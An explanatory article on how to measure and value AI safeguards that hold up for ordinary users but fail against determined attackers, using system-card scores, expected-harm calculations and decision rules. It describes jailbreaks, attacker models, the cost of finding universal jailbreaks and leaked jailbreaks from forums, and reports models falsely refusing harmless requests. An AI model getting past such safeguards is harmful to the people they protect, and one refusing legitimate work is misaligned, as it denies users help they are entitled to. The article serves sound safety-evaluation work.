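# AI safeguards that improve default behavior but fail under attack: how to measure and value them

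## Why one safeguard can have two very different scores

An AI **safeguard** is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or helping someone cause it. Companies that offer chatbots such as ChatGPT train their models to decline dangerous requests, filter what users write and what the models answer, and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. Many of these measures work well on the requests that most people make but fail against someone who sets out to beat them, so an evaluator must first decide whose requests to use when testing a safeguard.

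The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, gives two very different scores for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one test of severe biology requests, the most dangerous of OpenAI's three grades, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943, where 1 would mean a safe answer every time. On a different set of severe biology prompts, it refused to give unsafe help only 10.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 7.4% to 13.5%). It therefore failed about 6% of the time on the first test and 90% on the second.

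The two scores differ because the prompts came from different sources. The first set mixes synthetic prompts that OpenAI had kept out of training, prompts from red-teaming (deliberate attacks that a developer commissions on its own system) and prompts from real use. For the second set, OpenAI used attacker models, which are language models that write prompts to defeat other models. It instructed them to break past GPT models and assembled a fixed set of challenging prompts from the results. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the previous generation, did about as badly on that set, scoring 12.1%. OpenAI calls the low scores of both older models expected, and it is right, because the prompts were meant to beat those models.

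Suppose a model fails on 100 of 10,000 dangerous prompts, which gives it a score of 0.99. If a new test contains only those 100 prompts, the same model will score close to zero on it.

The 10.3% still matters, because an attacker sorts prompts in much the same way, discarding the ones the model refuses and keeping the ones that work. A random sample of dangerous questions is therefore a poor guide to what a patient attacker will get. But a fixed set of prompts doesn't show how much work went into writing them, since a prompt that took a minute to find counts the same as one that took a month.

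The adversarial set is also harder for the older models than for GPT-6 Astra, because the attackers wrote their prompts against Astra's predecessors. Astra refused 98.2% of the same severe biology prompts. Some of that gain is surely real, since half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. But an attacker who worked on Astra itself would presumably succeed more than 1.8% of the time. A good score on ordinary requests also doesn't guarantee a good score on adversarial ones. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, equals Astra's 0.998 on the ordinary severe requests but scores 81.3% on the adversarial ones.

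Neither score measures everyday use, because most people never make a severe biology request. Even the 0.943 comes from rare and difficult material. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts ordinary behavior by having GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations. It estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break the company's harassment rules. Because that figure is about harassment, it can't be compared directly with the biology scores, but the difference in scale is large.

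### The basic terms

**Default behavior** is what a system does when people don't try to get past its safeguards. A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting a model that gets past them. Some jailbreaks have to be rebuilt for each request, but a **universal jailbreak** works on many different prohibited requests, which makes it far more useful for a long project. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and aims to make them take a lot of time and resources to find. It had mixed success with GPT-5.6. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its testing, often within hours, though it could see inner workings of the safeguards that outside attackers can't.

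**Attack success rate** commonly means either the share of attempts that produce prohibited output or the share of targets that an attacker breaks within a fixed number of attempts, and the two can differ widely. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual figure may be lower or higher: repeating a prompt that has just failed gains little, but learning from the failure may gain a lot. Either way, a success rate means very little without the **attacker budget**, which is the attempts, time, money or skill that the test assumes.

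The **worst-case ceiling** is the most harmful help that a capable, persistent attacker can get from the system. It measures how severe the harm can be, while the attack success rate measures how often attacks work. A filter that blocks 99 attackers in 100 doesn't lower the ceiling if the hundredth gets everything the model can offer. How much that attacker gets depends partly on whether the jailbreak makes the model less competent. OpenAI measured this for the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found against GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its competence. With the safeguards on, the same attack solved 10.0% of the tasks at first, and none after OpenAI patched the weakness. That result doesn't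 show that the ceiling is zero, because a different attack may work better.

A safeguard can also make a **false refusal**, which means it blocks or refuses a legitimate request. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on both biology tests but be useless to a biology student. In the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.4 Thinking scores 0.961 on severe biology prompts, better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.943, but it refused about 30% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1%. It isn't obvious which model has the better safeguard, and someone who looks only at the severe prompts will choose GPT-5.4 Thinking without seeing how often it refuses legitimate questions.

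### What kinds of safeguard there are

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer trains it to decline dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, and may include known attacks in the training so that the model learns to resist them. Both biology scores reflect only this kind of safeguard, because OpenAI tested the model without the filters that surround it in the finished product.

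Those filters are mostly classifiers, separate models that inspect the user's input, the model's output or both. OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, then a slower model reasons about the flagged content and can block the answer. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier checks the answering model's internal activity as it writes. If the patterns look dangerous, the system holds back the answer until a separate check is complete.

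Monitoring looks for patterns across many messages or conversations that no single message would reveal, sometimes after the fact. Its findings can lead to account enforcement, which restricts the user rather than filtering the text. A suspicious account may get a stricter version of the model, lose access to sensitive capabilities, or be banned. OpenAI concedes that this is a "coarse tool", since professional network defenders can look much like attackers.

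Age and identity checks adjust the rules to the user. When OpenAI believes someone is under 18, it applies tighter limits on sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and several other subjects. Identity checks mostly loosen the rules, so a vetted laboratory or security team can get help that the public cannot.

Tests of a later model showed how much the choice of layers matters. SecureBio, an outside group that specializes in biological risk, tested several configurations of the same underlying model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In one test, which involved requests for help evading screening, an early variant with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused, while every variant with the full production safeguards always refused. A tester who saw only the early variant would have reported that the model had hardly any protection on this task.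 The protection depended on the outer layers, which testing the finished product alone would not have revealed. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with those classifiers off.

A safeguarded system can also score worse in outside testing than the bare model does in the developer's own test. SecureBio ran its BioTIER test, which mixes requests that a system should refuse with benign ones, on GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 99% of the benign ones. The safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore has at least three biology scores, and the 66.2% reflects SecureBio's judgment of what a model should refuse, which may differ from OpenAI's.

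### Who is on the other side

A score becomes useful once one knows whose behavior it stands for. It helps to sort the people who use a chatbot into five groups:

1. Ordinary users want help with work, study or daily life. They meet safeguards mainly through false refusals, and they benefit when a safeguard prevents a harmful answer that they never asked for.
2. Vulnerable users include children, people in a mental health crisis and people who have come to depend on a chatbot emotionally. An answer that would do nothing to most readers can hurt them.
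3. Casual misusers want something prohibited, try once or twice, and give up.
4. Determined novices keep trying, but they have little expertise in the harmful subject or in attacking AI models.
5. Skilled or well-funded attackers can find new jailbreaks or pay someone who can. Some criminal groups and state programs belong here.

OpenAI draws a similar line between the last two groups in its planning for biological threats. Its "High" capability level concerns a novice who pursues a known pathogen, and its "Critical" level concerns an expert who pursues a new one. For the novice, OpenAI worries less about one bad answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesizes that a would-be attacker needs repeated, tailored help over many steps and would run into refusals, blocks and bans along the way. Cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the GPT-5.6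 card makes the stronger claim that the effort an attack requires rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak.

That claim depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each attempt at a step has an even chance of getting past the safeguard. If the attacker can retry the same step after a refusal, the project takes about 20 attempts on average, and that number grows only in proportion to the number of steps. If every refusal sends the attacker back to the beginning, the average is about 2,000. A refusal on its own looks more like the first case, and a ban that takes away the attacker's account and progress looks more like the second. The argument fails in either case if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, because it works on every step. A novice can also copy a jailbreak that an expert has published and succeed as often as the expert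 with little effort, so the distinction between groups four and five holds only while jailbreaks stay secret.

The groups also overlap because a vulnerable user may try to get past a safeguard. A fifteen-year-old might lie about their age to see restricted material, or a person in crisis might keep asking about methods of self-harm after the model has declined to discuss them. Neither is an attacker in the usual sense, and the person most at risk is the one asking. OpenAI's evaluations for users under 18 include adversarial examples about self-harm, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, and its mental health tests use simulated users who are both realistic and adversarial. A safeguard that gives way on the second attempt may fail to protect a determined teenager, just as it may fail to stop a criminal, so we can't assume that default behavior matters only for vulnerable users and resistance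 to jailbreaks only for malicious ones.

A safeguard may help ordinary users, vulnerable users and casual misusers but barely slow a skilled attacker. Its value then depends on how often each group comes to harm or causes it, and how severe that harm is. Someone who thinks mainly about biological weapons may give it almost no credit, because a single success by a skilled attacker could outweigh everything else. Someone who thinks about teenagers and chatbots may value it highly, since the first three groups contain nearly everybody. Neither judgment can be right in general. Determined novices are the hardest group to account for. They are persistent enough to get past a weak safeguard but may lack the expertise to get past a moderately good one, and neither of GPT-5.6 Sol's two biology scores measures how they would fare.

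## How to calculate what an imperfect safeguard is worth

An evaluator can add up a safeguard's effects on different groups by putting them in a common unit. **Expected harm** is how often harm occurs multiplied by how severe it is, summed over all groups of users:

H = Σ N · q · b · e · s

For each group, N is its size and q is the share of its members who make a risky request. b is the chance that the safeguard fails for that group, e is the chance that such a failure causes harm that would not otherwise have happened, and s is the severity of that harm. The safeguard's value is H without it minus H with it, minus the value lost to its false refusals.

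The biology scores discussed above are relevant only to b. The other terms depend on who uses the system and what else they could use, which is why *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, treats a model's expected harm as something that changes with deployment. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) likewise weights the severity of a jailbreak by the likelihood that someone carries out the threat.

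The most similar published formula, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), covers only attackers. It multiplies the number of attacks per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI. The result also includes the added harm when AI worsens attacks that would have happened anyway. Someone who uses e instead has to count that added harm separately.

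Their inputs show how rough such estimates are. For cybercrime, they start from about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe their attack volumes and success rates as illustrative. For biological weapons, they find the evidence too thin to support any number.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. One unit of severity might stand for one person seriously hurt. For simplicity, the example leaves out determined novices and gives the number of risky conversations (N × q) directly.

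| Group | Risky conversations | Failure rate (b), without → with safeguard | Harm per failure (e) | Severity (s) | Expected harm, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 1,000,000 | 10% → 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 → 2 |
| Casual misusers | 10,000 | 100% → 20% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 → 2 |
| Determined attackers | 10 | 100% → 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 → 90 |
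| Total | | | | | 120 → 94 |

The percentage by which a safeguard cuts total harm is a misleading measure of its worth, because it mostly reflects how much harm remains that the safeguard hardly touches. When a successful attack has a severity of 100,000, the safeguard prevents 26 units of harm, a 22% cut. If the severity is 1,000 instead, harm falls from 21 to 4.9. That is a 77% cut, but it prevents less harm, only 16.1 units.

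If a successful attack has a severity of about 17,800, the harm that attackers still do equals the 16 units of harm that the safeguard prevents among vulnerable users and casual misusers. How much of the problem the safeguard seems to solve therefore depends largely on whether one rates a successful attack as more or less severe than that.

This calculation leaves out false refusals. If the safeguard also refuses 100,000 legitimate requests, it breaks even when roughly one in 3,800 of those refusals does a unit of harm, for instance because a nurse can't get an urgent answer about an overdose. With the lower attacker severity, the break-even rate is one in 6,200.

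Researchers faced the same trade-off earlier with image classifiers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reproduce a comparison of defenses against manipulated images. One defense made more mistakes on ordinary images and fewer on manipulated ones, so it was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another was never the best choice at any share of attackers. They also point out that some mistakes matter more than others, since losing an important email to a spam filter is worse than letting one advertisement through.

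### Is a safeguard worthless if attackers can bypass it?

A safeguard can reduce total harm even if every determined attacker gets past it. The argument that such a safeguard is worthless comes from computer security. It holds that an attacker needs only one way in and will look for the weakest point, so a barrier with a known hole protects nothing. In the example, this means setting b to 100% for determined attackers with or without the safeguard. Total harm still falls from 120 to 104, and all 16 units saved are among people who never look for the hole. The safeguard is worthless only if harm to those people doesn't count.

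A better argument is that even if the safeguard prevents 16 or 26 units of harm, the remaining 94 units are too much, so the company should not release the model. That may well be right, but it is an argument against the release. If the company releases the model anyway, someone who makes this argument should still want the safeguard in place.

Defenders of imperfect safeguards usually reply that the effort needed to defeat a safeguard deters attackers. Gilmer and colleagues give malware detection as an example. Companies often deploy statistical detectors expecting that a motivated attacker can fool them, but the detectors remain useful when attackers have little to gain from evading them or would have to change something expensive to do so. Similarly, few people would give up their spam filters, though these have never been perfect.

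How much deterrence a chatbot's safeguards provide depends on the price of beating them. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, estimated that price in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Finding a universal jailbreak with its toolkit cost $58 for Grok 4.5. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000. While $58 deters only people who were barely interested, $14,000 probably deters nearly all casual misusers and many determined novices, but a state program or a successful ransomware gang could easily afford it. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

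Deterrence can enter the formula in two places, so it is easy to count twice. It lowers q when people never try because they expect to fail, and it lowers b when people try and give up, if b is measured per person rather than per attempt.

A harder problem is that the effort needed to get past a safeguard deters the least dangerous attackers first. The formula multiplies averages, which is safe only if the attackers who get through are as dangerous as the ones who don't. Suppose that nine of the ten attackers in the example could never carry out an attack, while the tenth would succeed once in 1,000 times. The average is still 1 in 10,000. If the safeguard stops one of the nine, it has stopped 10% of attackers but prevented no harm, so the total for that group stays at 100 instead of falling to 90. An evaluator who credits a safeguard with a 10% reduction in attacks should at least check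 how dangerous the stopped attackers were.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Even when a safeguard fails completely, the failure adds little harm if the attacker already had an easier way to do the same thing. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this with research on stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Making the stickers takes skill and they may not work, while anyone can knock the sign over. The car's vision system fails either way, so the stickers add little to what a vandal could already do.

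This extra contribution is **marginal risk**, and it enters the formula through e. The term became common in AI policy through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to models whose weights anyone can download. An open language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but much of that information is also on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask analysts to name the threat and the people behind it, then establish the risk and the defenses that exist without the model. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this list and found six incomplete.

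Their two worked cases had very different results. For finding software vulnerabilities automatically, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. For sexualized images of real people made without their consent, they judged it considerable, because open image models let people with no special skill depict a specific person, some of these models run on a phone, and victims had already come forward. An estimate of e for one kind of misuse is therefore very little help in estimating it for another. Estimates also go out of date. The judgment about vulnerabilities concerned the models of early 2024, so it is not a sound basis for assessing a model as skilled at cybersecurity as GPT-5.6 Sol.

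Most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). One way to make the comparison, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is to estimate every step of a scenario without AI, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, before estimating what the model adds.

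The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success without AI, and each of ten successive models raises that chance by one percentage point. The tenth model adds one point compared with its predecessor, but ten compared with a world without AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supports using marginal risk because it keeps precautions in proportion, but warns that small increments can add up to an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing an open model with the developer's own previous release a "slippery slope", since nobody can recall weights after release.

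A blog post titled *marginal risk is bs* adds that a company can shrink its marginal risk by taking smaller steps, without slowing down. One reader responded with a calculation meant to correct the post's arithmetic. It assumes three developers, each 80% likely to build a system that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance that whichever gets there first has made it safe. The third developer raises the chance of catastrophe only from 86.4% to 89.3%. The reader's arithmetic is right, but it also shows that a small marginal risk can offer little reassurance when the total risk is high.

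These disputes are easier to resolve when the baseline fits the decision. Someone deciding whether to add a safeguard should compare it with what attackers would really do today, including the AI models they could use instead. Someone deciding whether the overall danger is tolerable needs to compare it with a world without AI, because a baseline that already includes AI would hide the danger AI adds.

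### Attackers who switch to another model

FAR.AI expects an attacker refused by one model to try several others. If another model would have given the same help, a failure of this model's safeguard changes less, so e is lower.

Suppose that four in five of the harmful attacks would have gone ahead with a rival's model. Then e for determined attackers drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, and the harm from those attackers attributable to this company's model is 20 without the safeguard and 18 with it. Total attributable harm falls from 40 to 22, or 45%. The percentage reduction has doubled, but the safeguard's value has dropped from 26 units to 18. The world is no safer, because the harm no longer counted would still happen through the rival's model.

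Companies could use this reasoning to justify weakening their safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six developers' safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They argue that misuse risk would stay the same only if attackers knew about the less protected model, could easily switch to it, and gained no advantage from using the two models together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths.

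Their argument about accidents is even stronger. A person in a mental health crisis probably isn't comparing the safeguards of different chatbots. If the chatbot they are using gives dangerous advice, it causes the harm, and the existence of a worse chatbot is no excuse. Weakening a safeguard exposes more people to bad answers whatever rivals do. So the possibility of switching chatbots may justify a lower e for determined attackers, and perhaps for casual misusers, but hardly for vulnerable users.

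Calculating the value of safeguards one company at a time can miss the benefit of improving them together. Suppose two equally capable models have equally weak safeguards. If only one company fixes its model, attackers can switch to the other, so each company correctly calculates that its own fix would prevent almost no harm. But fixing both models would prevent nearly all the harm. This is a reason to also estimate e for the whole group of available models, particularly if a regulator could require all of them to improve.

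### When someone publishes the jailbreak

The example assumes that casual misusers fail 80% of the time because they don't know how to get past the safeguard. A published jailbreak removes that obstacle for them, as it does for novices. If the 10,000 casual misusers in the example split a $14,000 cost of finding one, each would pay $1.40, and in reality most would pay nothing. Some of the jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's tests used building blocks from public forums and code repositories, which FAR.AI says a person could find in about fifteen minutes.

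If every casual misuser has a working jailbreak, harm from that group rises from 2 back to 10. Total harm then rises only from 94 to 102 with the severe attacks in the table, but from 4.9 to 12.9 with attacks of severity 1,000, where the safeguard's reduction in harm falls from 77% to 39%. A leaked jailbreak therefore most damages safeguards whose value comes mainly from stopping people who don't try hard, which are the ones that look best in this calculation. An easy jailbreak may also attract people who wouldn't have bothered before, which raises q.

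When a jailbreak is published on a forum, the company can read it too and fix the leak. If the company needs a month to notice and fix each leak, and one leak occurs per year, average harm from casual misusers is about 2.7 instead of 2. If the fix takes all year, the average is 10. A test score from the day of release doesn't measure repair speed, so that is worth estimating separately. A jailbreak that a skilled group keeps to itself helps few people but may work for much longer.

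### False confidence

A safeguard may change what the company does as well as how often the model fails. Managers who see an excellent score on ordinary conversations might release a more capable model, open it to more people, or drop another precaution that seems redundant. Those decisions could cause more harm than the safeguard prevents.

In the example with severe attacks, 90 units of attacker harm remain after the safeguard is in place. If the good score leads to a release that increases this harm by 29%, the increase cancels the safeguard's entire benefit. With attacks of severity 1,000, attacker harm would have to grow almost nineteenfold to do the same. False confidence is therefore a serious objection only when the worst attacks account for most of the total harm.

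There is good evidence that developers of safeguards can be overconfident. Gilmer and colleagues describe later work that found 18 proposed defenses for image classifiers to be less robust than their inventors had reported. In several papers, a defense scored better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, which makes sense only if the test was inadequate. Williams and colleagues suspect that AI companies may also overrate their own safeguards, because the companies seem to lack rigorous ways to check them and competition gives them a reason to overrate them.

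There is much less evidence for the remaining step, from overconfidence to a riskier release, because nobody has observed what the same company would have done with a worse score. Reporting the result against determined attackers next to the one for ordinary use is a sensible way to prevent misreading, but it may not always work. Even if the company is at fault for misreading the score, an evaluator who can predict the mistake should include its consequences in the estimate of harm with the safeguard, just as a road engineer would if drivers sped up on a safer road.

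### Expected value, worst cases and thresholds

The calculations above treat a small chance of a huge harm as equal to a large chance of a small one if probability times severity is the same. Many people find this unacceptable when the huge harm is a pandemic. *FUSE* (2026), a method for testing dangerous capabilities, provides a mild example from real models of how multiplying can hide a difference in severity. On a set of dual-use technical questions, GPT-3.5 answered every time, and its answers had an average severity of 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of its answers, but those it gave averaged 77.1. Multiplying severity by the share answered gives nearly equal scores of 69.6 and 69.0, but a person who got an answer from DeepSeek-V4-Pro would get more dangerous material on average.

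The main alternative is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome in the example is a successful attack of severity 100,000, which can happen with or without the safeguard. Under strict maximin, the safeguard would therefore get no credit for preventing 26 units of expected harm, and its false refusals might even count against it. Few people who worry about worst cases want that result. They usually want the company to withhold the model, or at least the dangerous capability.

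The case for maximin is strongest under what economists call Knightian or deep uncertainty, when people can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for saying how likely each one is. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Cass Sunstein, 2024) takes three conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about what they give up by playing safe, and the rejected options include outcomes that one can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise people could reject any option by imagining a disaster.

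Uncertainty sometimes doesn't matter because every plausible number gives the same answer. In Sunstein's example, a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion should go ahead whatever the probabilities are. Uncertainty does matter when the range includes both good and terrible results. Suppose that e for determined attackers in the example could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. Total expected harm with the safeguard in place would then range from 4.9 to 9,004 units. If the benefits of releasing the model are worth 1,000 units, the release could be clearly good or disastrous, and more testing of the safeguard won't settle which.

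Uncertainty about the size of the harm can make a safeguard's value just as hard to calculate. If the chance of a harm larger than x shrinks only in proportion to 1/x, expected harm is infinite, and it is still infinite after a safeguard stops a tenth of the attacks. Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that such "fat tails" can overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis when we don't know enough to put narrow limits on the damage. The economist William Nordhaus replied that this result depends on special circumstances, namely fat tails together with strong aversion to risk. Harm to a finite population is also finite, but the safeguard's calculated value may then depend mostly on the maximum harm the analyst assumes.

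Critics of maximin say that it assumes unlimited fear of risk, which nobody has. Sunstein replies that this charge assumes known probabilities, which are what is missing. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, so deep uncertainty doesn't exist. Sunstein answers that his two Labrador retrievers also act as if they had estimated the danger from passing cars, but that doesn't make their estimates reliable. He takes more seriously the objection that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often say, for instance, that a risk lies between 1% and 5%, and that range may be enough for an ordinary calculation.

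The most damaging objection to this rule is that removing every worst case also removes large benefits. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general for this reason. Worst-case reasoning is easier to defend for a few specific capabilities than for a whole model. A ban on advanced chatbots would plainly fail Rawls's condition that one care little about what one gives up. A rule that withholds detailed help with dangerous pathogens from anonymous users, but gives it to laboratories that have proved their identity, might pass, because the public loses fairly little and the worst case becomes less likely.

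Daniel Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, considers maximin a blunt tool and describes models that instead take a weighted average of the best and worst expected results. In the release decision above, the best result is a net gain of about 995 units and the worst is a net loss of about 8,004. Someone who puts more than about 11% of the weight on the worst result would hold the AI model back. The weight expresses an attitude rather than a measurement, so this method won't make an optimist and a pessimist agree, but it lets them see exactly what they disagree about.

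Threshold rules set a limit on acceptable risk and require more precautions above it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

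Under a threshold, a partial safeguard counts only if it brings harm below the limit. If the limit on attacker harm in the example is 95 units, the drop from 100 to 90 allows the release to go ahead. If the limit is 50, the same drop doesn't change the decision, and neither do the 16 units saved among everyone else. It therefore seems reasonable to use a threshold to decide whether to release a model and expected harm to decide whether to add a safeguard, since a company whose new model fails the threshold may still have an older model in use that the safeguard would improve.

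Koessler and colleagues favor risk thresholds in principle, partly because a limit fixed in advance makes it harder to rationalize whatever risk turns up. But they would have thresholds inform decisions, not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable and a strict limit rewards low estimates. In the example, a company that must get attacker harm from 90 units to below 50 can improve its safeguard until attackers fail about half the time, which may take years. It can also get the figure down to 45 in an afternoon by revising e from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

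## Tests of everyday and difficult conversations without a determined attacker

To estimate how often a safeguard fails ordinary and vulnerable users, evaluators need tests in which nobody is working hard to defeat it. In the simplest test, they send a model one plainly harmful request and grade the reply. In harder tests, they use conversations that earlier models handled badly, or have a simulated person in distress talk to the model at length. Researchers outside AI companies also pose as teenagers or people in crisis.

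### Single requests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes synthetic requests about suicide and self-harm. Some are clearly dangerous, such as a person in crisis asking for details of methods. Others are harmless, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. The rest are ambiguous because the person might be writing fiction, doing research or hinting at their own distress.

On the clearly dangerous requests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 98.7% and the older Opus 4.1 97.2%. Scores this high are weak evidence of which model is better. If the test had 1,000 prompts, the standard error on a score of 98.6% would be about 0.4 percentage points, about four times the gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Small tests also miss rare failures. A model that passes all 300 prompts in a test could still fail about 1% of the time, which would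 mean many bad answers in a popular service.

Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Its predecessor Mythos 5 and the related Fable 5 had already got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with those problems by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, on its own site, claude.ai.

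That repair doesn't automatically extend to apps that other companies build on Claude. Unless a company adds similar instructions, its users get the model's original behavior. Anthropic saw the same difference with Claude Opus 5, which handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the developer interface with no system prompt. An evaluator who tests only claude.ai may overrate the protection in a companion app that runs on the same model.

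Ambiguous requests are harder to grade because a refusal and a full answer can both be wrong. Opus 5 sometimes gave longer and more detailed replies than Anthropic wanted in conversations about harm reduction, which is advice that makes a dangerous activity safer for people who will do it anyway. A grader who checks only whether the model should have answered would miss the excess detail.

### Hard cases from real use

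OpenAI's older tests also became too easy, so it introduced Production Benchmarks, built from difficult conversations like those real users have with ChatGPT. It chose cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. A grading model checks whether the tested model's reply breaks OpenAI's policies. As in the biology tests, the tested model runs without its outer filters.

These benchmarks are a **hard-case evaluation**, a test built from conversations chosen because models tend to fail them. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 for nonviolent crime, 0.945 for self-harm and 0.708 for gore, and GPT-6 Astra did at least as well overall. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the self-harm score doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles 5.5% of conversations about self-harm.

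The choice of cases also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on new tests of this kind. The August 2025 version scored 0.273 on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and 0.507 on conversations about unhealthy emotional dependence. The October version scored 0.926 and 0.976, so failures fell by about 90% and 95%. Some of that fall probably comes from how the cases were chosen, because when a company picks cases that its existing models fail, a new model that fails equally often but on different cases will look better. OpenAI estimated that the update had a smaller effect, a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of what it wanted.

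GPT-5.6 Sol offers a better check, because OpenAI also forecast its behavior in ordinary use. In simulated conversations about mental health, 18% of GPT-5.5's replies broke the rules, compared with 0.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the forecast for ordinary use, the share of replies that broke the mental health rules fell only from about 0.03% to 0.02%. For sexual content, the hard-case score improved slightly, from 0.944 to 0.948, while the forecast rate of violations worsened by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%.

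The forecasts are rough. OpenAI applied a lenient statistical significance test to many categories at once, and its automatic labels can be imprecise for rare behavior. It also left out conversations that included images and those from users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models. Still, a forecast like this one is the better starting point for estimating the failure rate in the expected-harm formula, because you can't get that rate from a hard-case score.

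Hard cases are better than ordinary conversations for finding and fixing faults. If one ordinary reply in 5,000 breaks the mental health rules, a tester would have to read about half a million replies to collect 100 failures. A hard-case set yields that many failures in a few hundred conversations, which makes it practical to compare one version of a model with the next. But it measures how well a model handles known problems, so new kinds of failure can go unnoticed until someone adds cases for them.

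### Long conversations with people in distress

A person at risk may never make a request that looks dangerous by itself. They might mention losing a job, then giving away their belongings, and much later ask how long it would take anyone to notice they were gone. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals what the person intends. It also ran these tests with a system that combines warning signs from a user's different conversations. Astra improved significantly on all of these test sets, though the scores depend on someone's judgment of when the model should have recognized the person's intent.

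In most tests of long conversations, the earlier messages are fixed and the model writes only the final reply. OpenAI's dynamic tests instead use simulated users who react to what the model says, so a bad early reply can make the rest of the conversation worse. OpenAI also grades every reply instead of only the last, and the scores below are the share of replies that followed its policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
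|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.820 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.856 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.985 | 0.976 | 0.947 |

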